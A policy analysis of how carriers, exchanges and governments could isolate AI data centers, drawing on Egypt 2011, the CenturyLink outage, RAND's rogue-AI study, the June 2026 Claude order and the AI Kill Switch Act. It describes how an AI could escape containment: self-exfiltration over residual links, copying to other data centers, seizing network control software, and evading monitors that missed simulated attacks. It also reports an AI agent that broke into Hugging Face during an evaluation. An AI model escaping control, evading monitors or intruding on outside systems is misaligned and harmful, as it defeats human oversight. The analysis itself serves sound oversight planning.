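Carriers are eager for this business. Lumen has contracts with neoclouds, and IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen deploys 400G on a routed optical network* reports that it also has a deal to connect AI data centers for the developer Prometheus Hyperscale. Arelion expects AI service providers, which it calls "neoscalers", to depend on high-capacity connections like its own. It says its network reaches 95% of users in North America and Europe within a single hop, so a neocloud could reach most of its customers by buying from Arelion alone.

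A carrier can remotely shut off lit capacity or transit it sells to a neocloud, but not dark fiber it leases to one. The same is true for hyperscalers. Suppose a neocloud trains an AI model across two campuses. It buys transit from carriers A and B, and rents a lit connection between the campuses from carrier A.

| What happens | Effect on the neocloud | Effect on a hyperscaler that loses the same service |
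|---|---|---|
| Carrier A stops providing transit | Traffic moves to carrier B, perhaps with delays | Almost no networks become unreachable |
| Carriers A and B both stop providing transit | The campuses lose most or all of the internet | Most networks remain reachable through peering |
| Carrier A turns off the connection between campuses | The shared training run probably stops | The backbone uses another path, if it has capacity |

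Carriers therefore probably have more leverage over a neocloud like this one. Two companies can cut it off, while a few dozen could not fully cut off Google in the 2020 simulations. The neocloud's position is closer to that of McColo, the hosting company that went offline in 2008 when its two providers disconnected it.

The carriers would also have less trouble identifying a neocloud's connections. Lumen might not know which Google data center uses a leased strand, but if a neocloud has only one campus, everything it buys from Lumen probably serves that campus. Shutting off those connections would still affect every customer who rents chips there, including those uninvolved in the emergency.

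To cut off the data center, both carriers would have to act at about the same time. If they left even one backup connection of 10 gigabits per second, it would be far too slow for normal business but could carry a terabyte in about 13 minutes, enough to copy a large AI model to a computer somewhere else. McColo's spammers started up again as soon as the company found a third carrier.

A neocloud in a city with many carriers could probably replace a lost connection quickly. This would be harder at a remote site, and developers increasingly choose sites for their electricity supply rather than their connections to other networks. Obosyan describes a large AI data center that the company Firebird plans to build in Hrazdan, Armenia. As of April 2026, the South Caucasus had no Amazon region, Azure point of presence or Google edge site. Traffic from neighboring Georgia to Armenia can leave the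 region through Turkey and come back, even though fiber runs toward the Armenian border. Obosyan's company belongs to the same group as an Armenian carrier, so Obosyan has an interest in promoting the region. But a data center there would probably depend on a few regional carriers to reach most of its customers.

AI services don't yet account for much of the traffic on these carriers' networks. Lumen says AI traffic on its public internet backbone grew more than elevenfold between April and early November 2026 but was still a small percentage of the total. Arelion calls its AI traffic minimal. A carrier could probably stop serving one AI site without disturbing much of its other business, though it would lose that customer's payments.

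A neocloud can reduce its carriers' leverage by connecting to more networks and leasing dark fiber. Its customers can also reduce that leverage. For example, a hyperscaler that rents most of a neocloud's site may extend its own backbone into the building. The carriers that sell transit to the neocloud would then have little control over the hyperscaler's traffic.

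## Cutting off through carriers and exchanges

A single carrier or exchange operator can stop only part of a hyperscaler's traffic. The best evidence for what several could do together comes from events unrelated to hyperscalers' data centers, including one in which a government disconnected its own country.

### Egypt, January 2011

On the evening of January 27, 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered the country's internet providers to shut down. Egypt then had about 23 million internet users. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, by Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, reconstructs the shutdown from public BGP records.

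| Time (GMT) | What happened to Egypt's IPv4 address blocks |
|---|---|
| January 27, 20:00 | Other networks have routes to 2,928 blocks |
| January 27, 20:24 | The first 15 blocks disappear, all from one provider |
| January 27, 22:12 | The main withdrawal begins; about 2,500 blocks disappear within 20 minutes |
| January 27, 23:30 | 176 blocks remain |
| January 31, 20:46 | A provider that had stayed online loses all 83 of its blocks |
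| February 2, 09:29 | Routes start to return; more than 2,500 blocks are back by 09:56 |

In about three hours, 94% of Egypt's address blocks disappeared from the world's routers, and most stayed away for five and a half days. One provider stayed online until January 31. It served Egypt's stock exchange and two large banks, which led to speculation that the government had deliberately spared it.

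The shutdown had other gaps. Routes for IPv6, the newer addressing system, stayed up throughout, probably because nobody thought of them. Some of the state-controlled provider's address blocks also remained reachable through foreign carriers.

Withdrawing a route stops other networks from sending packets in, but packets can sometimes still get out. Dainotti and colleagues saw this in traffic sent to a huge range of unused addresses. Computers infected with the Conficker worm contact addresses at random, and some in Egypt kept doing so during the shutdown. Other infected computers, which needed instructions from a controller, apparently missed the start of a coordinated scan on January 31 and joined in only after Egypt's routes came back. A data center that lost its routes this way would lose nearly all ordinary connections, because they need replies, but it might still be able to send data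 one way.

The order was effective because only a few large companies handled Egypt's international connections, so the government had few companies to instruct. The state-controlled provider also ran the facility where most of the country's undersea fiber ended. In Libya, which had three shutdowns over the following weeks, a single state-owned network dominated the system. During the third and longest shutdown, the routes stayed up while someone filtered out the packets, so BGP records alone would not have revealed the shutdown.

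Egypt's providers controlled the routes to their own customers. A hyperscaler announces its own addresses from PoPs in many countries, so an order to one country's carriers would leave most of those announcements in place. If Google had a cloud region in a country like the Egypt of 2011, foreign users could still reach it as long as Google's fiber across the border kept working. A state company that controlled the cable landings might be able to cut off that access too. State control of the landings, the second of Egypt's two conditions, would therefore matter more against a hyperscaler than the first.

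### The CenturyLink outage of August 2020

On August 30, 2020, CenturyLink (now Lumen) accidentally took most of its own network offline. The network included Level 3, which was even better connected than Google, so few single-carrier failures could be bigger.

The outage began after a customer made a routine request for CenturyLink to block traffic from one address. CenturyLink sent out blocking rules with Flowspec, a BGP extension that delivers filtering instructions to many routers at once. According to Medina and Kesavan, in *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis*, the rule went out with wildcards instead of the single address, and the filters that should have caught the mistake failed. The rule then prevented CenturyLink's routers from keeping their BGP sessions open.

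In *August 30th 2020*, Prince (2020) suggests that the problem lasted so long because each time a router reconnected, it may have received the bad rule and lost its sessions again. Prince runs Cloudflare, which had connections to CenturyLink in 48 cities.

According to CenturyLink's incident report, as summarized by BTW Media, the outage began at 10:04 UTC. Engineers found the rule at about 14:00 and blocked it at 14:14, and the network was stable by 15:10. Outside observers put the end between 14:30 and 15:30, and one later study puts the outage's total length at more than eight hours. These figures differ because a carrier's routers can recover before all its customers do.

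Cloudflare measured a 3.5% drop in global traffic. Nearly all of it came from CenturyLink's own internet subscribers in the United States, who had lost their only connection. It was early Sunday morning there, so the same failure on a weekday afternoon would probably have caused a larger drop.

Like a hyperscaler, Cloudflare connects to many networks, so its experience suggests how a hyperscaler's traffic might respond. Within eight minutes, its software had stopped using CenturyLink in all 48 cities and moved the traffic to other carriers. The move wasn't instant everywhere because the software first checked how much spare capacity those carriers had. Connection errors fell by half immediately and then to about a quarter of their peak. Cloudflare couldn't fix many of the remaining errors because they involved websites whose hosting companies connected only through CenturyLink.

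Arouna, Livadariu and colleagues studied a much wider set of networks in *On Large-scale IP service Disruptions Dependencies*. They found that 88% of the affected networks switched to a different neighbor, mostly over backup links they already had. In the worst period, 8% of the pairs of networks they examined couldn't reach each other, but about 80% recovered within 15 minutes. Small networks were affected most. More than half of the affected networks had trouble with every address block they announced. Most of those were customers of CenturyLink's customers, so they may never have chosen to depend on CenturyLink.

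Catchpoint's *CenturyLink Outage and Everything That Went Down With It* (2020) lists Amazon and Microsoft, whose Xbox Live gaming service was affected, among the companies with connection problems. It doesn't report that any of their data centers became unreachable.

### Routes that wouldn't go away

Normally, a company whose carrier fails can withdraw its routes from that carrier, and the rest of the internet then uses another path. During the CenturyLink outage, this often didn't work. ThousandEyes, where Medina and Kesavan worked, was a CenturyLink customer. It withdrew its routes, brought in Cogent as a replacement and shut down its link to CenturyLink. Even so, CenturyLink kept telling other networks that it could reach ThousandEyes.

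Other customers had the same experience. Jenkins (2020), in *Centurylink having a bad morning?*, told a mailing list for network operators that traffic was being lost because the carrier kept advertising the routes. Bush (2020), in *Major Level3 (CenturyLink) Issues*, considered the stuck routes more damaging than the original fault and complained that CenturyLink's report did not address them.

According to Catchpoint, CenturyLink's main network appeared in about 14% of the IPv4 routes that one public monitor collected before the outage, and in about 8% during it. Catchpoint blames poor planning by the networks that still used CenturyLink, but some of them had probably tried to leave and failed.

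How the outage affected each company depended partly on luck. The restaurant-booking service OpenTable lost many of its packets throughout the outage. The video-call service GoToMeeting had been using only CenturyLink, but it quickly switched to a backup carrier, GTT. CenturyLink kept announcing the old routes to GoToMeeting, but most networks preferred GTT's. Medina and Kesavan think this was because GTT was so well connected.

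Other large carriers eventually had to disconnect from CenturyLink. NTT replaced its connection with one through Cogent about three hours after the outage began. Telia disconnected an hour later, at CenturyLink's request, to reduce the large number of route updates that CenturyLink's routers were trying to process.

A carrier that refused a hyperscaler's traffic would probably do less harm than CenturyLink's accidental outage did, because the route would disappear from other networks' routing tables. During the outage, CenturyLink's stale routes kept drawing packets into its network, where they were lost. But the outage affected CenturyLink's own customers most, and it wasn't limited to any one data center.

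It also encouraged network operators to rely less on big carriers. On the same mailing list, Tomas Lynch proposed treating a Tier-1 carrier like any other network that will sometimes fail, and peering more to prepare for outages. Schmidt (2020) replied that Lynch was addressing people who already agreed with him.

### A failed exchange in London

Arouna and colleagues also studied a failure of more than six hours at LINX, the London exchange operator, on March 23, 2021. Four hours in, a faulty switch at one site dropped a lot of traffic, and members shifted to other routes, including some through the exchanges in Amsterdam and Frankfurt.

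The failure affected 91% of LINX's members, but only 21 had trouble with all their address blocks. About 57% of members rerouted entirely over backup links, and the others also used links that hadn't been visible before. About 85% of the pairs of networks in the study recovered quickly.

A hyperscaler that lost its port at one exchange would have even more alternatives than most of these members. Its smallest peers might not have such alternatives, since small networks were again the most likely to fail.

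### RAND's study of a global shutdown

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, considered cutting connections on a far larger scale. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A month later, Vermeer (2025) asked in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* whether the United States could stop such an AI on short notice without other countries' help.

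Vermeer defines a rogue AI as one that operates outside human control and in ways its developers and users didn't intend. The study assumes the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. One option is to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI can't multiply or coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do this, each depending on different people.

| What would stop | Whose cooperation it would take | What might still work |
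|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Nearly all the Tier-1 carriers, most of them probably based outside the United States | Routes through smaller carriers and private networks |
| The naming system (DNS) | The 12 organizations that run its top-level "root" servers: nine in the United States, and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan | Connections that use numerical addresses, and names that other servers have stored |
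| Physical connections | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites, with almost every country's agreement | Private links, and any cables or satellites left running |

Shutting down the naming system would involve the fewest organizations, most of them American, but Vermeer doubts it would work. Names exist mainly for people's convenience, and an AI could store the numerical addresses it needed. Even ordinary users would keep some access for about a day, until the stored names expired.

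The routing option rests on a more doubtful assumption. Vermeer expects that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if every Tier-1 carrier withdrew its routes at once. That may be roughly right for ordinary networks, because most of their best paths still go through a transit provider. It fits the hyperscalers poorly, because in the 2020 simulations they could still reach most networks without the Tier-1 carriers. Many of those connections might be very slow, but they could be enough for an AI that only needed to send instructions to its copies. Vermeer acknowledges that a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

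Physical disconnection is the least effective approach. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active exchanges, and companies have built or planned more than 600 subsea cables. Vermeer concludes that even if someone disabled every exchange, the big content companies' private interconnects, fiber and cables would remain. Traffic would probably slow down rather than stop.

Any of these shutdowns would also do enormous damage, because hospitals, banks, power grids and armed forces all rely on the internet to some extent. A shutdown would contain the AI but not remove it, and people would have to organize the removal without the internet. Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread, and urges governments to plan together before a crisis.

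The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data center, though Vermeer thinks they are probably an essential part of any strategy. Its findings therefore apply to a single data center only by inference. Isolating one site should be much easier in some ways, because it has a limited number of links, all leading to one place, and nobody has to persuade every country. But the private connections that Vermeer expects to survive a global shutdown are the ones that hyperscalers use most.

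### One region, three losses

Suppose a hyperscaler's cloud region exchanges 120 terabits per second (Tbps) with the outside world. Of this, 80 Tbps is traffic with the company's other data centers, and 40 Tbps is traffic with users and other companies.

Of the 40 Tbps that passes between the hyperscaler and other networks, 30 goes over private interconnects, 6 across three exchanges and 4 through two transit carriers. All 120 Tbps enters and leaves the region on four fiber routes, which can carry 60 Tbps each. The hyperscaler owns one route and leases the others from three different carriers.

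Outsiders now try to isolate the region, and each group keeps up its refusal while the next one joins in.

| What the region loses | Who has to agree | What stops or waits | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Two transit carriers | 0.1 Tbps stops | 119.9 Tbps |
| Exchange ports | Three exchange operators | Another 0.4 Tbps stops | 119.5 Tbps |
| Leased fiber | Three carriers that lease out fiber | 59.5 Tbps of copying waits | 60 Tbps |

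**Transit.** The two carriers can refuse the region's traffic remotely, within minutes. This stops only traffic to networks with no other path, such as hosting companies reachable only through CenturyLink. In the 2020 simulation, Google could not reach 0.25% of networks without its transit providers, and the same share of 40 Tbps is 0.1 Tbps. The carriers' other 3.9 Tbps moves to private links. If either carrier also sold home broadband, its subscribers would lose access to the region too, so more traffic would stop. Much more traffic would also have to move if the region relied on carriers to bring in most distant requests, as Amazon's regions do by default.

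The three exchange operators disconnect the hyperscaler's ports. This mainly affects small providers, but most of them also buy transit from a carrier that still exchanges traffic with the hyperscaler. In this example, 0.4 Tbps of traffic stops because some providers' only other route was through the two carriers that have already refused to exchange traffic with the hyperscaler. The remaining 5.6 Tbps takes longer paths. The ports also carry traffic for the hyperscaler's other regions, so disconnecting them disrupts services unrelated to the emergency.

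The private links now have to carry 39.5 Tbps instead of 30. If they had been running at half their capacity, they could carry this, but only if the spare capacity was in the right places, and it isn't always. On August 21, 2025, requests from a single customer on AWS filled all the direct links between Amazon and Cloudflare, one of which had already lost half its capacity to an earlier fault. Cloudflare (2025) reports that Amazon withdrew some routes to relieve the congestion, which pushed the traffic onto other links and filled those too. If something similar happened in the example, far more than 0.5 Tbps could become unusable, even though the routes still existed.

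**Leased fiber.** Losing fiber affects traffic between the hyperscaler's own data centers as well as traffic with outside networks, which was all the other losses affected. Each of the three carriers has to work out which strands serve the region, send staff to disconnect them and break its contract. After the first carrier disconnects its fiber, the region has 180 Tbps of capacity for 119.5 Tbps of traffic. After the second, it has 120 Tbps, which is just enough. The hyperscaler has to hold back traffic only after the third carrier disconnects.

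With 60 Tbps left, the cloud provider's traffic software would probably prioritize user traffic. That traffic needs 39.5 Tbps, leaving 20.5 Tbps for copying data between data centers, which normally uses 80 Tbps. Customers might notice little for the first few hours, although their backups would fall behind.

By this point, up to eight companies have cooperated, fewer if some of the transit carriers also lease out the fiber. They have stopped or delayed half of the region's traffic, mostly the least urgent. An AI system inside could still copy itself to the hyperscaler's other data centers within minutes, using a thousandth of the remaining capacity.

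The private interconnects also still work. To close them from outside, every access network and company at the other end, possibly hundreds of them, would have to refuse the region's traffic. Even then, the region could send data over the hyperscaler's own fiber to a data center in another country, which could forward it from an address that nobody had agreed to block. The hyperscaler's staff could close that route remotely.

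## Government orders to the company itself

A hyperscaler can isolate its own data centers within minutes, as Facebook did by accident in 2021. A government that can't get enough outsiders to act together could instead order the company to isolate its data centers. The closest the United States has come was in June 2026, when an order from the Commerce Department led an AI company to turn off its two newest models worldwide, though nobody disconnected a network.

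### The June 2026 order on Claude

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, getting it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

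Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company disabled both models for everyone late that day. Its other models stayed available.

The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. It didn't order a shutdown, and Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could therefore exclude foreign nationals quickly only by cutting off all users.

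Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a license for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

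Both grounds are open to challenge. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely isn't an export if they don't receive the technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that rivals can train their own models on many of those answers. But its rules exclude the machine-readable form of software from the relevant controls, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

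A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later, Commerce let some American organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the license requirement for both models. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on July 1. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

The order worked within hours because Anthropic chose to obey it, despite thinking the government was wrong, and controlled the software that accepted requests. Anthropic had to restore access separately on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. An order to a model's developer can therefore stop people from using the model in data centers the developer doesn't own.

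But an export rule only limits who may receive a technology. If a model were causing harm on its own from inside a data center, blocking prompts from foreign customers might do little to stop it.

Other companies have cut off more than the law clearly required. In 2019, Adobe announced it would end its services throughout Venezuela to comply with a US order, then got a license and restored them within weeks. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company under new EU sanctions, and restored them days later. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) found no public evidence that the EU had specifically told Microsoft to suspend or restore the services. Suspending everything first can be the safest choice for a multinational company that fears breaking sanctions.

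### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the government a more direct power by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order some AI companies to stop their systems. It would also require those companies to be able to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026.

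The bill covers an AI system if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties only if it operates such a system or one that incorporates it, offers the technology to others (for example, as a hosted service), and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

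Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop the system from answering requests or doing other work for users, known as inference
- end all users' access, or suspend particular accounts
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, giving it less computing power or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", such as an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage also counts.

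The secretary, acting through the head of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, could issue an emergency order after deciding that an incident had occurred, but would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A credible risk of an incident wouldn't be enough. However, the list of incidents includes concealment and loss of control, so the secretary wouldn't have to wait for deaths or damage.

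The company would have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had finished. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order, so the process could move much faster than revoking a cable landing license.

Fines would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned just $500 million a year from its AI system could owe that much after 25 days of defiance. A hyperscaler could afford to hold out much longer. The department could fine a company only after notice and a hearing, so the fines would probably come after the emergency. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go to court.

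### The developer or the cloud company

Lieu's office describes the bill as a duty on developers, but the definition depends on who operates a system and sells access to it.

| Company's role | Would the bill cover it? |
|---|---|
| Develops a model, runs it and sells access | Yes, if it meets the cost and revenue tests |
| Sells access to another company's model on its own cloud | Probably, if it operates the system and earns enough from it |
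| Rents servers to a developer that runs its own model | Probably not |
| Uses a model only inside the company | No |

Both the developer and the cloud company could therefore have duties for the same model. Google could also be covered as the developer and operator of its own models. But a neocloud that only rents out chips would probably have no duty to help, even though its staff could turn off the chips' power.

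The bill also doesn't mention data centers, fiber or routes. A company could comply by building software that stops a model from running, without being able to isolate the building. The software would be enough for a system that responds to its controls, but less useful if a copy of the model were already running on machines the company didn't control.

Training is another gap, because stopping inference would only end a model's work for customers, and a model still in training has none. The broader duty to be able to "shut down" a system might cover training, but only if the system counts as covered technology belonging to a covered company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to others.

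### Supporters, critics and the testing exception

Supporters want the government to have clear authority before it needs it. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu's office says Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. It also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies able to stop their systems will win more customers, just as brakes let people drive faster.

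CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, calls the required capability a deliberate weakness that attackers would try to use. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access, and researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. The piece also argues that the bill gives CISA too much discretion, that revenue and computing costs are poor measures of danger, and that foreign governments won't want American AI that Washington can turn off.

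The bill is only partly comparable to the Clipper Chip. The company would keep the switch and its staff would use it, while the government would get no remote control of its own and no access to anyone's data. But a single control that can stop every copy of a model is dangerous if an intruder gets hold of it or an employee uses it by mistake.

The more serious problem is an exception for testing. Two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation, and the model involved was unreleased. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have applied to the event its sponsors cite as a reason to pass it. The government could argue that the test ended once the agent attacked an outside company.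 The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing".

In late November 2026, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Section 706 and the power to close wire facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president emergency powers over radio and wire communications, which could, in some circumstances, include closing a communications network. Congress added the wire powers in January 1942, just after the United States entered the Second World War.

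Under the wire provision, the president may "cause the closing of any facility or station for wire communication" and have its equipment removed. The president may also let a government department use or control the facility, with fair compensation to the owner. Wire communication includes signals sent by cable, so the wording seems broad enough to cover optical fiber and the equipment that runs it.

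Before using these powers, the president must proclaim that there is a war, or a threat of war, involving the United States, and must consider their use necessary for national security and defense. The powers end no later than six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can end them earlier. The conditions for closing radio stations are looser and include a public disaster or "other national emergency". A foreign government's AI attack might amount to a threat of war, but an American company's AI system that went wrong by itself probably wouldn't, even if it did as much damage.

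Lawyers disagree about whether the wire powers in section 706 cover the internet, and the case of a private backbone is harder. Those who think the powers do cover the internet start from the word "any". The part on closing wire facilities applies to "any" facility and doesn't mention carriers, unlike the part that lets the president give priority to urgent messages. In 2010, the sponsors of a Senate cybersecurity bill argued that section 706 already gave the president nearly unchecked power over communications networks, and presented their bill as a narrower replacement.

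However, Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs in 1942. The same provision lets the president suspend the communications regulator's rules for wire facilities, which suggests that Congress meant regulated companies. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to read sweeping powers into old laws that don't clearly grant them. That objection would be strong against an order to close the whole internet, but weaker against a wartime order to close one data center's fiber links. No court appears to have settled the question.

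Unlike the Kill Switch Act, Section 706 allows the government to take control of a facility, so officials could legally act without the owner's consent. They would still need people who understood the network. Without the company's help, government staff would presumably take even longer than the hours Facebook's own engineers needed in 2021.

The penalties in section 706 are also out of date. The section itself sets a maximum fine of $5,000 for a company that willfully disobeys, although a person can go to prison for up to a year, or up to 20 years if they intended to harm the United States.

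### Backbones that sell no service to the public

Most American telecoms duties apply to companies that offer to carry the public's communications for a fee. When Google copies email between two data centers, it isn't offering that service to anyone, so its backbone is mostly outside these rules. Even selling home internet access doesn't make a company a regulated carrier under federal law, because in January 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the regulator's attempt to treat internet providers as carriers.

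A 1994 US law requires ordinary carriers to design their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps, but it exempts equipment that carries traffic for private networks. Operators of private backbones have no similar general duty to be able to stop traffic on request, though Google, Meta and others have promised to be able to do so on particular subsea cables.

EU law defines an electronic communications network broadly enough to include a private backbone, but most of the duties in the EU's 2018 telecoms code apply to public networks, meaning those used wholly or mainly to provide services to the public. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the code with a Digital Networks Act. Carriers had wanted binding rules for their disputes with large content and cloud companies, but the Commission chose a voluntary process. That process might help with a dispute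 like Deutsche Telekom's with Meta, but it wouldn't make Meta disconnect a data center. The proposal's emergency planning is mainly meant to keep networks running.

EU cybersecurity law comes closer, because the NIS2 directive covers cloud and data center companies whether or not they sell telecoms services, and lets national authorities give them binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. The country where a cloud company has its main EU establishment normally supervises it. If an Irish authority supervised a company with a data center in Germany, German officials might need Ireland's help in an emergency.

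European politicians have worried more about outsiders shutting down their services than about being unable to shut them down themselves. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as wanting to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four levels by how well they are protected from foreign control. Government agencies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work.

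Britain has something closer to a general power. Its Communications Act 2003 lets a minister direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a communications network when public safety or national security requires it. The wording isn't limited to public networks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would also regulate large data centers and let a minister give binding directions to the companies it covers on national security grounds. Neither power is specific to AI, and both depend mostly on the company complying.

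### When the company won't or can't comply

Anthropic obeyed the June order even though it thought the evidence was weak. Another company might go to court first, especially if obeying meant closing a data center holding other businesses' data. Microsoft has promised to challenge orders that would suspend its European operations, and it keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if Microsoft had to stop service. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has its own management and staff living in the EU, and Amazon designed it to keep operating if it loses its connection to the rest of the world.

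These arrangements protect customers from a foreign government, but they would also hinder a cutoff in a real emergency. If the US government ordered Amazon to isolate a site in this European cloud, managers in Seattle might have to persuade staff in Germany, who could be under a conflicting order from their own government. Chavez thinks such arrangements can slow a cutoff but can't prevent one, because an American company still has to obey American law.

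A willing company also has to know what to turn off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says that advanced AI systems run across many machines, so they can't be stopped by unplugging just one. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. If the staff can't identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, they must pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an AI system with a fast connection could copy itself to another data center in much less than 30 minutes.

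Nobody can order a shutdown in time if the monitor misses the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in 10 trials. The monitor never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. Real attacks might be easier or harder to detect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed.

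The hardest case is a company that has lost control of its own network. Facebook lost access to its network in 2021 without any AI being involved. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, dismisses as science fiction scenarios in which a rogue AI changes the passwords on its servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. But an AI system that had taken over the network's control software could lock the engineers out deliberately, and it might also reverse their attempts to withdraw routes.

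A fine of $20 million a day would be useless if the company already wanted to comply. The government could instead send people into the data center with the company's engineers to disconnect equipment by hand.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that stop working unless they receive valid authorization. Whoever issued the authorizations could stop a data center's AI work without help from the company, its carriers or its network engineers. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says manufacturers would need to make them much harder to bypass. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them, and chips already installed in data centers would keep running without it.
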